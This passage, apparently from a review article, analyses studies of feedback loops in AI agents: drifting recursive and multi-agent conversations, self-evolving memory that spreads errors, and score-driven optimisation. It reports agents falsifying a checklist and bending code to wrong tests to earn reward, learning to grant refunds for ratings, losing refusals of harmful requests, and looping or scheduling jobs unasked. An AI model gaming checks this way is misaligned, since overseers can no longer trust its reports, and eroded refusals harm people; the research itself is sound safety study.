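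Tacheny ran each loop only once, and sampling is random. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much runs vary, using 30-step loops in which GPT-4o-mini continued a growing transcript. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. The gap between Tacheny's two loops is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. But one run without oscillation is weak evidence that a loop doesn't oscillate, because it is compatible, at 95% confidence, with oscillation in up to 95% of runs.

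Kaplanski also inserted text into running loops to see whether they recovered. About 40 tokens of text that fitted the conversation were enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster from an undisturbed copy. Most of that figure is noise, since 35% would have differed without the insertion. The largest effect beyond chance was 32 percentage points, at 400 tokens.

The disturbance lasted more often when the loop kept more of the transcript. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens left about 36% of runs still outside their original cluster at step 30. With the full history, the figure was about 50% for 400 tokens and 75 to 80% for 1,500. The inserted text dropped out of the shorter transcript after 10 to 15 steps. Kaplanski points out that a loop with a shorter transcript is also harder to correct once it has drifted, because the correction drops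 out too. If an agent summarises its old context, the summary may keep the error and omit the correction.

These figures come from a single author and one company's models. They also show only which embedding cluster the text falls in, so a run that returns to its original cluster may still contain a false statement.

### What happens when two models debate

When two agents answer each other, each one's output becomes the other's input. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models from a set of seven debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model arguing for and the other against. For comparison, each model also debated a copy of itself.

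The debates between copies started out alike and moved towards a different region of the embedding space for each model. Ko and Geiping support this with a separation score, which divides the average squared distance between two models' final responses by the spread of one model's own. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation. But if $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the two spreads and $D$ is the distance between the centres, the score is

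$$S = \frac{W_A + W_B + D^2}{W_A},$$

which is above 1 even when the two sets overlap completely. Two identical sets would score 2, and the reported scores run from 1.50 to 4.08. The repeated runs are better evidence. Selected debates ended in similar regions with three different random seeds, and the models also separated when neither had a side to defend.

When different models debated, their final responses were generally closer together than when each debated its own copy. The average reduction in distance was 23.6%, ranging from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual end region, and Claude Haiku about a quarter. These two figures are probably too high, because random variation in a model's debates with its copy would look like movement towards the partner.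 A separate test avoids this problem by having another model score the transcripts for comments on the conversation itself, which Claude Haiku often makes. Haiku's partners made more of these comments with Haiku than with their own copies.

When copies of a model discussed a topic without assigned sides, their support settled at a level particular to that model and did not become steadily more extreme. In the mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutrality, while Grok kept its position.

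Conversations can drift further when the agents have no task. Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's 2025 report that when copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other, at least 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. One proposed but unconfirmed explanation is that each copy replied in a slightly more positive tone than its partner had used. That would be a loop gain above 1, and the growth would have ended when there was hardly any vocabulary left.

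### Why loops between agents are harder to predict

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that systems which adapt to one another can produce dangerous feedback loops and unpredictability. Testing each agent alone can miss these loops. For example, suppose an agent keeps half of its own error on each turn, so that alone its error would shrink toward zero. If two such agents each also pick up 60% of the other's error, and both start with an error of 10, each error becomes $5 + 6 = 11$ after one turn and keeps growing by 10% per turn.

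The strength of this coupling depends on which models are paired. In Ko and Geiping's debates, GPT-4o mini ended 10% closer to Grok 4.1 than expected from the two models' own debates, but 68% closer to GPT-4.1 nano. A result for one pair may not hold for another, or for the same pair after either model is updated.

There is less evidence about larger groups of agents over longer periods. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects from 847 simulated workflows that drift begins after a median of 73 interactions and then speeds up, though the acceleration may simply reflect the simulation's assumptions. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that a society of agents cannot combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanged safety. Complete isolation would remove any outside reference that could reveal a decline in safety.

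### The exchange that ran for nine days

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with email, a chat server, memory files and permission to run commands. Because the agents could store information as well as exchange text, this is a less pure test of a text loop than the debates.

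The looping experiment began with a false alarm. Two agents appeared to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It then turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers decided to produce a real loop, and made four attempts:

- They asked an agent called Ash to check its files until nothing had changed. It stopped after about three minutes.
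- They asked Ash to monitor a file while also writing the time of each check into it. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
- They asked Ash to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
- They told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question.

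The last exchange ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Shapira and colleagues give both figures as totals "so far", so the final ones may be higher. The two agents began to design a protocol for coordinating agents without being asked, and Flux scheduled a recurring job to check for new messages from Ash. The paper reports that the owner eventually intervened.

In the first section's terms, this was a failure to stop rather than a runaway. Usage averaged under 7,000 tokens a day, which a spending alarm would probably miss. The agents were also following their instructions, which required a new question after every answer.

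Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and one case is enough for that. It does not show how often they happen, because the researchers chose their instructions to cause them. The attempts that ended on their own do not show that such loops are rare either.

If each of $n$ agents answers a message from any other with probability $p$, one message causes $p(n-1)$ replies on average. This average is the loop gain, and it rises with the number of agents. For two agents that always answer, the gain is 1, and the exchange neither grows nor dies out. If each ignored one message in 20, the exchange would last 20 messages on average. With three agents that always answer, the gain is 2, and a single message leads to 1,024 replies in the tenth round. With eleven agents, each would have to answer fewer than one message in ten to keep the gain below 1.

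An agent may not be able to lower $p$ by itself. In another of the study's cases, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who addressed it. It had no way to mute the channel, so the harness would have had to impose the limit.

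## Experiments on agents that learn from their own stored experience

The loops in the previous section ran mostly through context. An agent that learns from its stored memory works in a longer cycle:

1. It carries out a task, such as answering a refund request.
2. The harness stores the task together with the run, meaning the actions and their results. Some systems also store a rule that a model infers from the run.
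3. When a new task arrives, the harness searches the memory for the most similar earlier tasks, usually by comparing embeddings.
4. It puts those records into the prompt as examples. The agent handles the new task, and that run can be stored in turn.

The model's weights stay the same throughout, so everything the agent has learned is text that a person could read or delete.

### Which runs to store

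*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared four storage rules on three agents. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records (2,392 tasks), one plans a car's path over the next three seconds (2,000 tasks), and one identifies attacks in network traffic (1,200 tasks). The agents mostly used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and started with 100 to 180 stored examples.

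Under the first rule, the memory never changed. Under the second, every run went into it. Under the third, a language model decided which runs to keep. Under the fourth, the researchers kept a run only if it matched the known right answer, which stood in for a careful human reviewer. The percentages of tasks done correctly were:

| Storage rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
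| Fixed memory | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Store everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Model as filter | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Ground-truth filter | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that learned nothing, though only slightly worse for network attacks. The ground-truth filter did best in every case. It is an outside reference because the agent cannot change the right answers.

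The model filter nearly doubled accuracy on health records but did worse than fixed memory on driving. For driving, a model judged whether the planned path headed roughly towards the goal, stayed on the road and avoided collisions. The test was stricter, requiring the path to stay within 2.5 metres of the true one on average. The two filters added almost the same number of driving runs, 981 and 998, so the difference lay in which runs they chose. Only about 740 runs under the model filter met the test's standard, so at least a quarter of the runs it added were failures.

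By the same calculation, more than half of the health-records runs that the model filter added were wrong, yet accuracy rose. The health-records agent retrieves four examples at a time and the driving agent only one, so a bad example may have done less damage when three others accompanied it. Xiong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Experience-following and error propagation

The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It makes a good memory useful, but it also causes error propagation, in which an agent copies a mistake from a stored run and then saves the new run, including the mistake, to memory.

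The one-line loop from the first section shows how this can make storing everything harmful. Suppose an agent gets 80% of tasks right after retrieving a correct record and 30% after retrieving a wrong one. With a fully correct memory it scores 80%. If each batch of its own runs then replaces the memory, its next scores are 70%, 65% and 62.5%, approaching 60%. The loop gain is 0.5, the difference between the two success rates, so an agent that follows its records more closely has a higher gain. A filter that keeps 90% of the right runs and half of the wrong ones would hold the score at about 71%, and a perfect filter would hold it at 80%. (This leaves out the main benefit of a growing memory, which is that it contains closer matches to each new task.)

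To measure how much errors in memory hurt the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues let it retrieve the same earlier tasks but replaced the stored paths with the true ones. The agent did better at once. The gap between its performance with stored paths and with true ones widened over the run when the agent stored everything or used the model filter. With the ground-truth filter, the gap closed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent's own records worked slightly better than the true paths. In another test, they added random errors to the starting examples, and performance fell quickly within 500 tasks even though the memory never grew.

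Deleting records can help, but it depends on the same evaluator that admits them, so a faulty evaluator can both let in bad records and remove good ones. One rule removed any record that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor average results. With ground truth as the evaluator, this raised accuracy on health records from 38.89% to 42.65%. Also removing rarely used records resulted in 42.88% accuracy with 248 stored records, compared with 1,012 without deletion. With a model as the evaluator, deleting poor records lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.67% to 53.08%.

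### How a wrong rule can return after its deletion

Raw runs are long, so many systems store short rules instead. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a further problem with storing rules, called error reproduction. Suppose a support agent has stored the false rule that guests who cancel late never get refunds. It follows the rule, refuses ten guests and closes their cases. Later a model reads those ten runs to extract lessons. Because every late cancellation ended in refusal, it writes the same rule again, even if it never saw the original.

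Deleting the original rule therefore isn't enough. The ten runs are still there, and so are any rules that a model has already inferred from them. Wang and colleagues split the chance of a return into three factors. Let $q$ be the probability that the runs used to write a new rule include some made under a faulty rule, $\alpha$ the probability that the new rule is then faulty too, and $\eta$ the probability that the system stores it. Each time a model writes a rule, the chance of storing a faulty one with faulty ancestry is

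$$q \cdot \alpha \cdot \eta.$$

With values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the product is about 11%. An operator can reduce any of the three values, for example by excluding the affected runs, which makes $q$ zero but requires a record of which rules were in the prompt during each run. The product isn't a loop gain, since it doesn't measure how many new faulty rules each old one leads to.

The evidence that this happens in practice is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as faulty if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often when they had retrieved it than when they had not. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often than other rules, by up to 55 percentage points. But a rule for difficult tasks would be flagged merely because the tasks are difficult, and so would its descendants. Wang and colleagues give no group sizes for this comparison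 and describe the result as an association, not a cause.

### Anti-Persistence over ten rounds

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Anti-Persistence, which stores runs and outcomes but never rules. For each new task, the system looks up how similar tasks went and chooses whether to show the agent the old runs as they are or have a model write one of three kinds of guidance: action patterns from successes, an overall strategy from successes, or warnings from failures. After the task, it discards the guidance and keeps the run. This removes one feedback path, but wrong guidance can still influence later guidance through the run it shaped.

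They tested it on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld), with three open models. Each of the ten rounds had 50 training tasks. After every round they froze the memory and tested the agent on held-out tasks. The success rates after the last round, averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, were:

| Design | Success (%) |
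|---|---|
| No memory (ReAct) | 40.6 |
| Stored rules | 49.0 |
| Stored runs and rules | 49.3 |
| Stored reflections on past attempts (Reflexion) | 52.9 |
| Stored runs | 53.5 |
| Anti-Persistence | 59.9 |

Despite the paper's title, storing rules beat having no memory in all nine combinations, though it was less effective than storing runs from the same experience. Memory made agents worse mainly with Llama-4-Scout, the weakest of the three models. On household tasks, for instance, ExpeL, another rule-storing system, lowered its score from 29.3% to 7.2%.

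Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine combinations. The two it lost were both with Gemma-4-31B, to Reflexion on household tasks (97.3% against 98.0%) and to stored runs and rules on science tasks (54.1% against 56.3%). The science result could easily be chance, since Anti-Persistence's score there varied by 6.3 points between repetitions. Its advantage over plain stored runs averaged about 8 points for the other two models and 3 for Gemma. It needed practically the same number of model calls per task as stored runs (9.3 against 9.5), though the paper reports its number as the lowest.

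A fairer test of discarding guidance is to change only that step. When Wang and colleagues let the system keep its guidance for later tasks, Llama-4-Scout's success on household tasks fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, while that of Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model, fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%. On shopping tasks, success fell by 12.3 points for Llama-4-Scout and 6.7 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next. They did not run this test on Gemma, so it is unclear how much discarding guidance matters for a model that makes fewer bad rules.

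Two smaller experiments with Qwen had mixed results. On 30 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated world of apps and people, correct rules written in advance raised success from 23% to 40%, while wrong ones lowered it to 20%, a difference of one task. A wrong rule may do less harm than a right one does good, at least the first time an agent reads it. On shopping tasks, having a stronger model, GPT-5.5, screen each new rule before it was stored raised the rule-storing agent's success from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%, so rules that pass a stronger model's screening can still be worse than guidance written for the task at hand.

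### Harmless experience and harmful requests

All these results concern whether agents complete their tasks. Memory can also change which tasks they are willing to do. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents gather experience only from harmless tasks, such as ordinary web browsing and household chores. They then gave them harmful requests and counted an answer as unsafe if the agent carried the request out, as judged by GPT-4o. The measure is called the attack success rate. They tested seven models, from the small Qwen3-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, on three benchmarks:

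| Benchmark | Average before (%) | Average after (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART (web) | 47.1 | 59.0 | 17.0 to 23.0 | 65.0 to 77.0 |
| Agent-SafetyBench (web) | 48.8 | 52.2 | 34.6 to 37.7 | 56.6 to 58.4 |
| SafeAgentBench (household) | 22.5 | 30.2 | 30.1 to 39.0 | 15.6 to 21.2 |

The rate rose for every model on every benchmark. In a second experiment, the memory kept growing while the agents worked, and the researchers tested the agents every 20 steps. Unsafe behaviour rose sharply at first, then stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In runs of more than 800 steps, unsafe behaviour kept getting worse.

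A longer prompt can weaken a model's refusals by itself, so Zhao and colleagues also tested replacing the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART was 37% without memory, 51% with it and 38% with the extra instructions. The other four models in this control showed much the same pattern, so the increase came from the content of the memories rather than their length. Retrieving more records at a time also made the agents less safe.

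The likely reason is that every record shows an agent completing a task, never declining one. When the researchers reviewed the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, most involved steps that were harmless in the original task, such as lighting something or opening and placing an object. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, memory had mainly corrected formatting errors that had previously stopped the agent from finishing. Those agents had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones, but not necessarily more willing to follow them. Removing risky-looking records would therefore address only the first kind of case, while better refusals would address both.

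Adding examples of refusal to the memory largely stopped the rise in unsafe behaviour, even when the memory also contained harmful tasks that the agent had carried out. But the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had learned to refuse too readily. Experience-following can make an agent either more unsafe or more prone to refuse, depending on which kind of record dominates its memory.

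### Shortcuts learned from good ratings

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement that leads an agent to harmful behaviour without any attacker "misevolution". They tested a coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. Over three rounds of ordinary software repair, the agent stored strategies from its past work, and its refusal rate for requests to write malicious programs fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and in the remaining quarter it neither refused nor succeeded. A one-sentence instruction to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

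The researchers also tested a subtler failure, in which an agent repeats whatever earned good ratings before, even if it no longer serves the user. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings followed by a new request. In one case, a medical agent had earned praise for reassuring patients and telling them to breathe deeply, but the new patient had a gunshot wound. An answer counted as unsafe if it followed the successful pattern against the interests of the user or the business, for example by offering a refund nobody had asked for. Leading models gave unsafe answers in more than 60% of cases, but never when they had no memory.

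Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, these cases show how an agent responds to a misleading memory but not how often it would form one. In a 100-round simulation of customer service, an agent using Qwen2.5-72B formed one itself. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. An operator watching for slow drift would have had no warning, although the test consisted of only ten questions every ten rounds and could not have shown a small earlier decline.

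Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge of what was unsafe. The average percentages of unsafe answers were:

| Area | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48.2 | 80.9 |
| Customer service | 0.9 | 89.1 |
| Medicine | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Finance | 0.9 | 31.8 |

The sales cases are a poor measure of memory's effect, since the models failed almost half of them even without memory. The other three areas show a clear effect, though each percentage for a single model is probably based on only ten cases. Newer models were not generally safer. With memory, GPT-5.2's failure rate rose from 0% to 100% in customer service and from 0% to 50% in medicine, but stayed at 0% in finance.

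Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any area, with or without memory, which shows that a model can read a misleading history without following it. But it became less safe on all three of Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks, so its resistance to tempting shortcuts did not protect it from the effect of harmless experience.

Misevolution can arise from an agent's workflow as well as its memory. Shao and colleagues also let a program rearrange a coding agent's workflow to improve its score on programming problems. The new workflow wrote three drafts and combined them. This seemingly harmless change lowered the refusal rate from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the combining step favored detailed answers and a harmful program is more detailed than a refusal.

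### Tools that agents make and reuse

An agent can also store a program it wrote and use it as a tool later. In Shao and colleagues' test, the agent first gets a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and may save a tool for it. The second task looks similar but could be dangerous. For example, the new archive might contain a file path designed to reach outside the chosen folder. A run counted as unsafe if Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the agent handled the second task without the necessary precautions. Across eight models and 25 cases, 65.5% of runs were unsafe.

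Only about half of that figure comes from a flaw returning through storage. The saved tool was vulnerable in 34.5% of runs, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly. Liu and colleagues found that newer models reused tools unsafely in 24% (GPT-5.2) to 56% (Gemini 3 Pro) of cases. The rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a perfect score on the memory cases.

Liu and colleagues report a rate of 0% for all models before they could store tools, but this baseline is of little use. Their measure counts only reuse of stored tools, so an agent without any must score zero. They do not compare the results with an agent that writes new code for the second task, which might well make the same mistake. Unlike code written for one task, however, a flawed stored tool can spread the same weakness to every task that calls it. Both groups also found that agents readily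 adopt malicious code from the internet, but that is an outside attack, not a feedback loop.

### Weighing the gains against the risks

The accuracy gains and safety losses come mostly from different agents on different tasks, so one can't be subtracted from the other. They may have the same source, because the ground-truth filter, which gave the largest gains, keeps only successful runs, and records of completed tasks weakened refusals in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. A team that improves its filter for accuracy should therefore not expect safety to improve too. None of these studies tested whether the filters that most improve accuracy also weaken refusals, or whether Anti-Persistence keeps an agent safer.

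The accuracy results depend more on weak models than the safety results do. Xiong and colleagues tested two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but only on driving and only with fixed memory or the ground-truth filter. Their finding that storing everything is worse than storing nothing therefore comes only from GPT-4o-mini. Keeping rules also harmed Llama-4-Scout's results far more than Qwen's. A stronger model may write fewer wrong rules and notice more of the wrong rules it retrieves, so these losses could shrink as models improve.

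The safety decline appeared in both large and small models, including most of the leading ones available in January 2026. How much it matters depends on what the agent can do and who can send it requests. A support agent that can only look up bookings and issue small refunds has few ways to carry out a harmful request, but it is exposed to the rating shortcut every day. For a browsing or coding agent that takes instructions from strangers, losing half its refusals would probably outweigh a ten-point gain in accuracy.

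Both kinds of agent need to be retested after each substantial update, using a fixed set of requests that never enters the memory. A bad memory is easy to remove if the operator has kept an earlier copy, unlike the damage to the weights in model collapse. Restoring a copy from before round 60 would have fixed the refund agent, but the agent could then have learned the same behavior again from the same rating system.

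## Experiments on loops steered by a score or by user approval

The refund agent in the previous section concluded from one high rating that refunds earn high ratings. Many pipelines favor high scores by design. They produce several versions of an answer, a prompt or a model and keep the one with the best score, or they train on whatever scored well. Goodhart's law, as usually worded, describes the result: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*).

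### Why the winning version looks better than it is

Suppose a support team tries out many prompts, and an automatic grader scores the answers that each one produces. The prompts' true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, and so does the grader's error, which is independent of quality. The prompt with the highest score is probably good, but the grader has probably overrated it too. If quality and error both follow bell curves, Gao and colleagues show that the real share of the winner's lead is, on average,

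$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}} = \frac{100}{100 + 100} = \frac12.$$

The highest-scoring of 100 prompts would score about 35 points above average but actually be only 18 points better. If the grader's error had a standard deviation of 20, the top prompt would score 56 points above average but be only 11 points better, so a less accurate grader would make the measured improvement larger and the real improvement smaller.

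In this example, trying more prompts still never does harm. That changes if the grader has a blind spot. Suppose one prompt in 100 makes the model promise every guest a refund, which the grader scores at 60 points above average although the quality is 20 points below. The winner's average lead over a typical prompt is then:

| Prompts tried | Score, no blind spot | Quality, no blind spot | Score, blind spot | Quality, blind spot |
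|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 11 | 25 | 8 |
| 100 | 35 | 18 | 51 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 23 | 60 | −20 |

A team that tests ten prompts has a 90% chance of not testing any of the bad kind. If the team tests 1,000, one of the bad kind gets the highest score nearly every time, and that score keeps rising as the number of prompts grows.

### A prompt optimiser that stopped finding patients

In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a pipeline that decides whether a clinical note mentions a symptom and rewrites its own prompt. Clinicians had labelled 400 notes for shortness of breath (present in 23%), chest pain (12%) and brain fog after Covid (3%). Pythia worked on half of the notes, and the researchers kept the other half for validation. All of Pythia's agents used Llama 3.1 70B.

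The loop tries to reach targets for sensitivity (the share of notes with the symptom that it finds) and specificity (the share of notes without the symptom that it correctly clears). In each iteration it picks a target it has missed. One agent explains every error that counts against that target, and a second agent uses the explanations to write a new prompt. The second agent adds exclusion rules to reduce false alarms, or adds signs to look for if the loop is missing cases.

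For brain fog, sensitivity on the validation notes swung between 1.0 and 0.0 over seven iterations. An attempt to improve specificity made the prompt too strict, the next correction made it too lenient, and the pattern repeated. This resembles the overcorrecting loop in the first section, since nothing limits how much one rewrite can change the prompt. The swings occurred even though Pythia returned to the previous prompt whenever the overall score fell on the notes it was working on.

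At two points the pipeline found no cases of brain fog at all, yet its accuracy was 95% to 97%. If $p$ is the share of notes with the symptom, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \cdot \text{specificity}.$$

With $p = 0.03$, about six of 200 notes mention brain fog, so a program that always answers "no" is right 194 times, or 97%. A program that finds all six but raises 20 false alarms is right only 90% of the time. Accuracy of 95% with no cases found means the pipeline missed all six and also raised four false alarms.

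Cagan and colleagues therefore also report F1, which ignores the notes that the pipeline correctly cleared:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{cases found}}{2 \times \text{cases found} + \text{false alarms} + \text{cases missed}}$$

They tried two remedies. A guiding agent watched the loop and told it to change direction whenever the results failed to improve. A selector agent let all seven iterations finish and then chose the prompt with the best F1 on the notes Pythia had worked on. The F1 scores on the validation notes were:

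| Symptom | First iteration | Seventh iteration | Guiding agent | Selector | Best iteration in hindsight | Experts' word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Chest pain | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The guiding agent did as well as the selector on shortness of breath. It did worst on brain fog, where its prompt scored 0.47 on the notes the agent had worked on and zero on the others, because it had learned peculiarities of a handful of cases. A web summary by the same group, CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), attributes this failure to stronger oscillation, but the paper reports that the guiding agent reduced the oscillation on the notes it worked on.

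The selector chose the first iteration for all three symptoms. Stopping there would have given the same results, so the experiment supports keeping old versions but gives little reason to run the loop longer. The selector's often-quoted 331% advantage over the experts' word list on brain fog is also less impressive than it sounds, because the word list flagged every note.

Cagan and colleagues conclude that instability gets worse as the symptom gets rarer. Sensitivity did swing more for rarer symptoms, partly because each misread note counts for more when fewer notes mention the symptom. One misread note changes sensitivity by 17 points for brain fog and by about two for shortness of breath. The loss of F1 by the seventh iteration did not follow this pattern. It was 64% for brain fog, 17% for chest pain and 45% for shortness of breath, the most common of the three.

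Choosing the best-scoring past version may not always be the best policy. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent optimising a prompt for competition mathematics passed over the prompt with the best validation score and wrote a new one from what it had learned during the search. The new prompt solved 52.0% of 150 test problems and the other solved 49.3%, but this difference of four problems is too small to show which prompt is better.

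### Revising an essay for a judge

A loop can also optimize for a score within a single task, without training or a saved prompt. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking, and several groups demonstrated it in 2024. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model revise 23 college application essays five times each. A second copy of the same model judged every draft against a written rubric and suggested changes. Three human readers per essay scored the drafts by the same rubric without knowing which draft they had.

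With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores. The human readers saw no lasting improvement and rated the last drafts lower than the ones before. Both scores kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or fell.

When the researchers showed the same model one essay at a time, without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so using a language model as the judge does not by itself explain the gap. The gap appeared when author and judge saw the same history, and it grew when they shared more of it. Pan and colleagues suggest that shared context leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. This supports giving a grader its own context window, as Anthropic does in the service described in the first section. The gap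 became statistically insignificant when one copy saw one earlier round and the other saw three. The reason for this is less clear, and with 23 essays per setting, a moderate gap could have gone undetected.

Pan and colleagues also describe a concurrent study in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. This failure differs from the inflated essay scores because the engagement score did not measure toxicity, so the tweets could have become more toxic even if the score was accurate.

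### Changing the approach after seeing the reward

The essay and tweet loops refine an output, but a loop can also refine a policy, the agent's approach to a task. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of research tasks they could not finish and a checklist file. The models could earn the reward only by editing the checklist to make the work look complete. After a failed attempt, the harness showed the model its reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better.

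In 10,000 single attempts, GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist. With repeated attempts and reflection, it falsified the checklist in 2% of runs, and the other models did so in up to 97%. Testing an agent one attempt at a time can therefore miss what it does in a loop. The experiment cannot show how often this would happen in ordinary work, because the task could not be completed honestly.

In the checklist study, more capable models found the weakness in the reward rule sooner and more often, whereas in the essay study GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did. These results are compatible because the essay study used the same model as writer and judge, so a stronger writer was also a better judge. The checklist study used a fixed reward rule, so greater capability only made the models better at finding its weakness.

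### What happens when two tests are wrong

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 184 programming problems. For each problem, they swapped the expected outputs of two of the visible tests, which made those tests wrong. After each attempt, they showed the model one test that its program had failed and let it revise the program. They used hidden tests, all correct, to measure whether the program worked.

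All six models became less accurate over eight revisions. Most lost the most accuracy at the first revision, when they changed a program to satisfy a wrong test, and did not recover. Claude kept getting worse from turn to turn, though it had improved steadily when the tests were correct. GPT-5 went back and forth, changing a program to satisfy a wrong test and then undoing the change when a correct test failed.

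The swapped tests make a correct program unstable in the sense of the first section, because it always fails two tests and each pass through the loop pushes the model to change it. Few models responded by writing the expected answer into the code. The most common error for most models, at 40% to 70% of the total, was to reinterpret the problem so that the wrong test made sense. This reinterpretation is harder to spot in a review than a hard-coded answer. It also may not count as hacking, since a programmer who trusts a faulty test makes the same mistake without trying to cheat.

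GPT-5 sorted these errors into types, and its labels matched the researchers' in 47 of 50 cases. Many studies rely on a language model's judgement in this way. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) criticises current methods for often depending on a model that reads the agent's reasoning afterwards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) avoids part of this dependence by recomputing the right answer where the agent cannot see it.

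### The over-optimisation curve

When a score is also used to change the model's weights, the pressure to raise it can build up over thousands of updates. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score highly on the reward model. To measure how far this can go, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human comparisons are expensive. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the large one. They then optimised against a small model and checked the results with the large one.

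They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's outputs are distributed as they were at the start and grows as the distribution moves away. With $d$ as its square root, the true gain was

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{for choosing the best of } n \text{ answers,}$$

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

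The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. In the first formula, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. The small reward model's score keeps rising past the peak, so nothing in the loop signals when to stop.

Choosing the best of $n$ finished answers is slow to overoptimize the score, because its divergence from the original model is only $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If quality peaked at a divergence of 4, reaching the peak would take about 150 answers, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model because each update starts from the last one, though it also needs more divergence to reach its peak. Penalizing divergence worked like stopping early and did not raise the true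 quality reached at any given divergence. More comparisons and larger reward models did help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the expected gain cannot exceed

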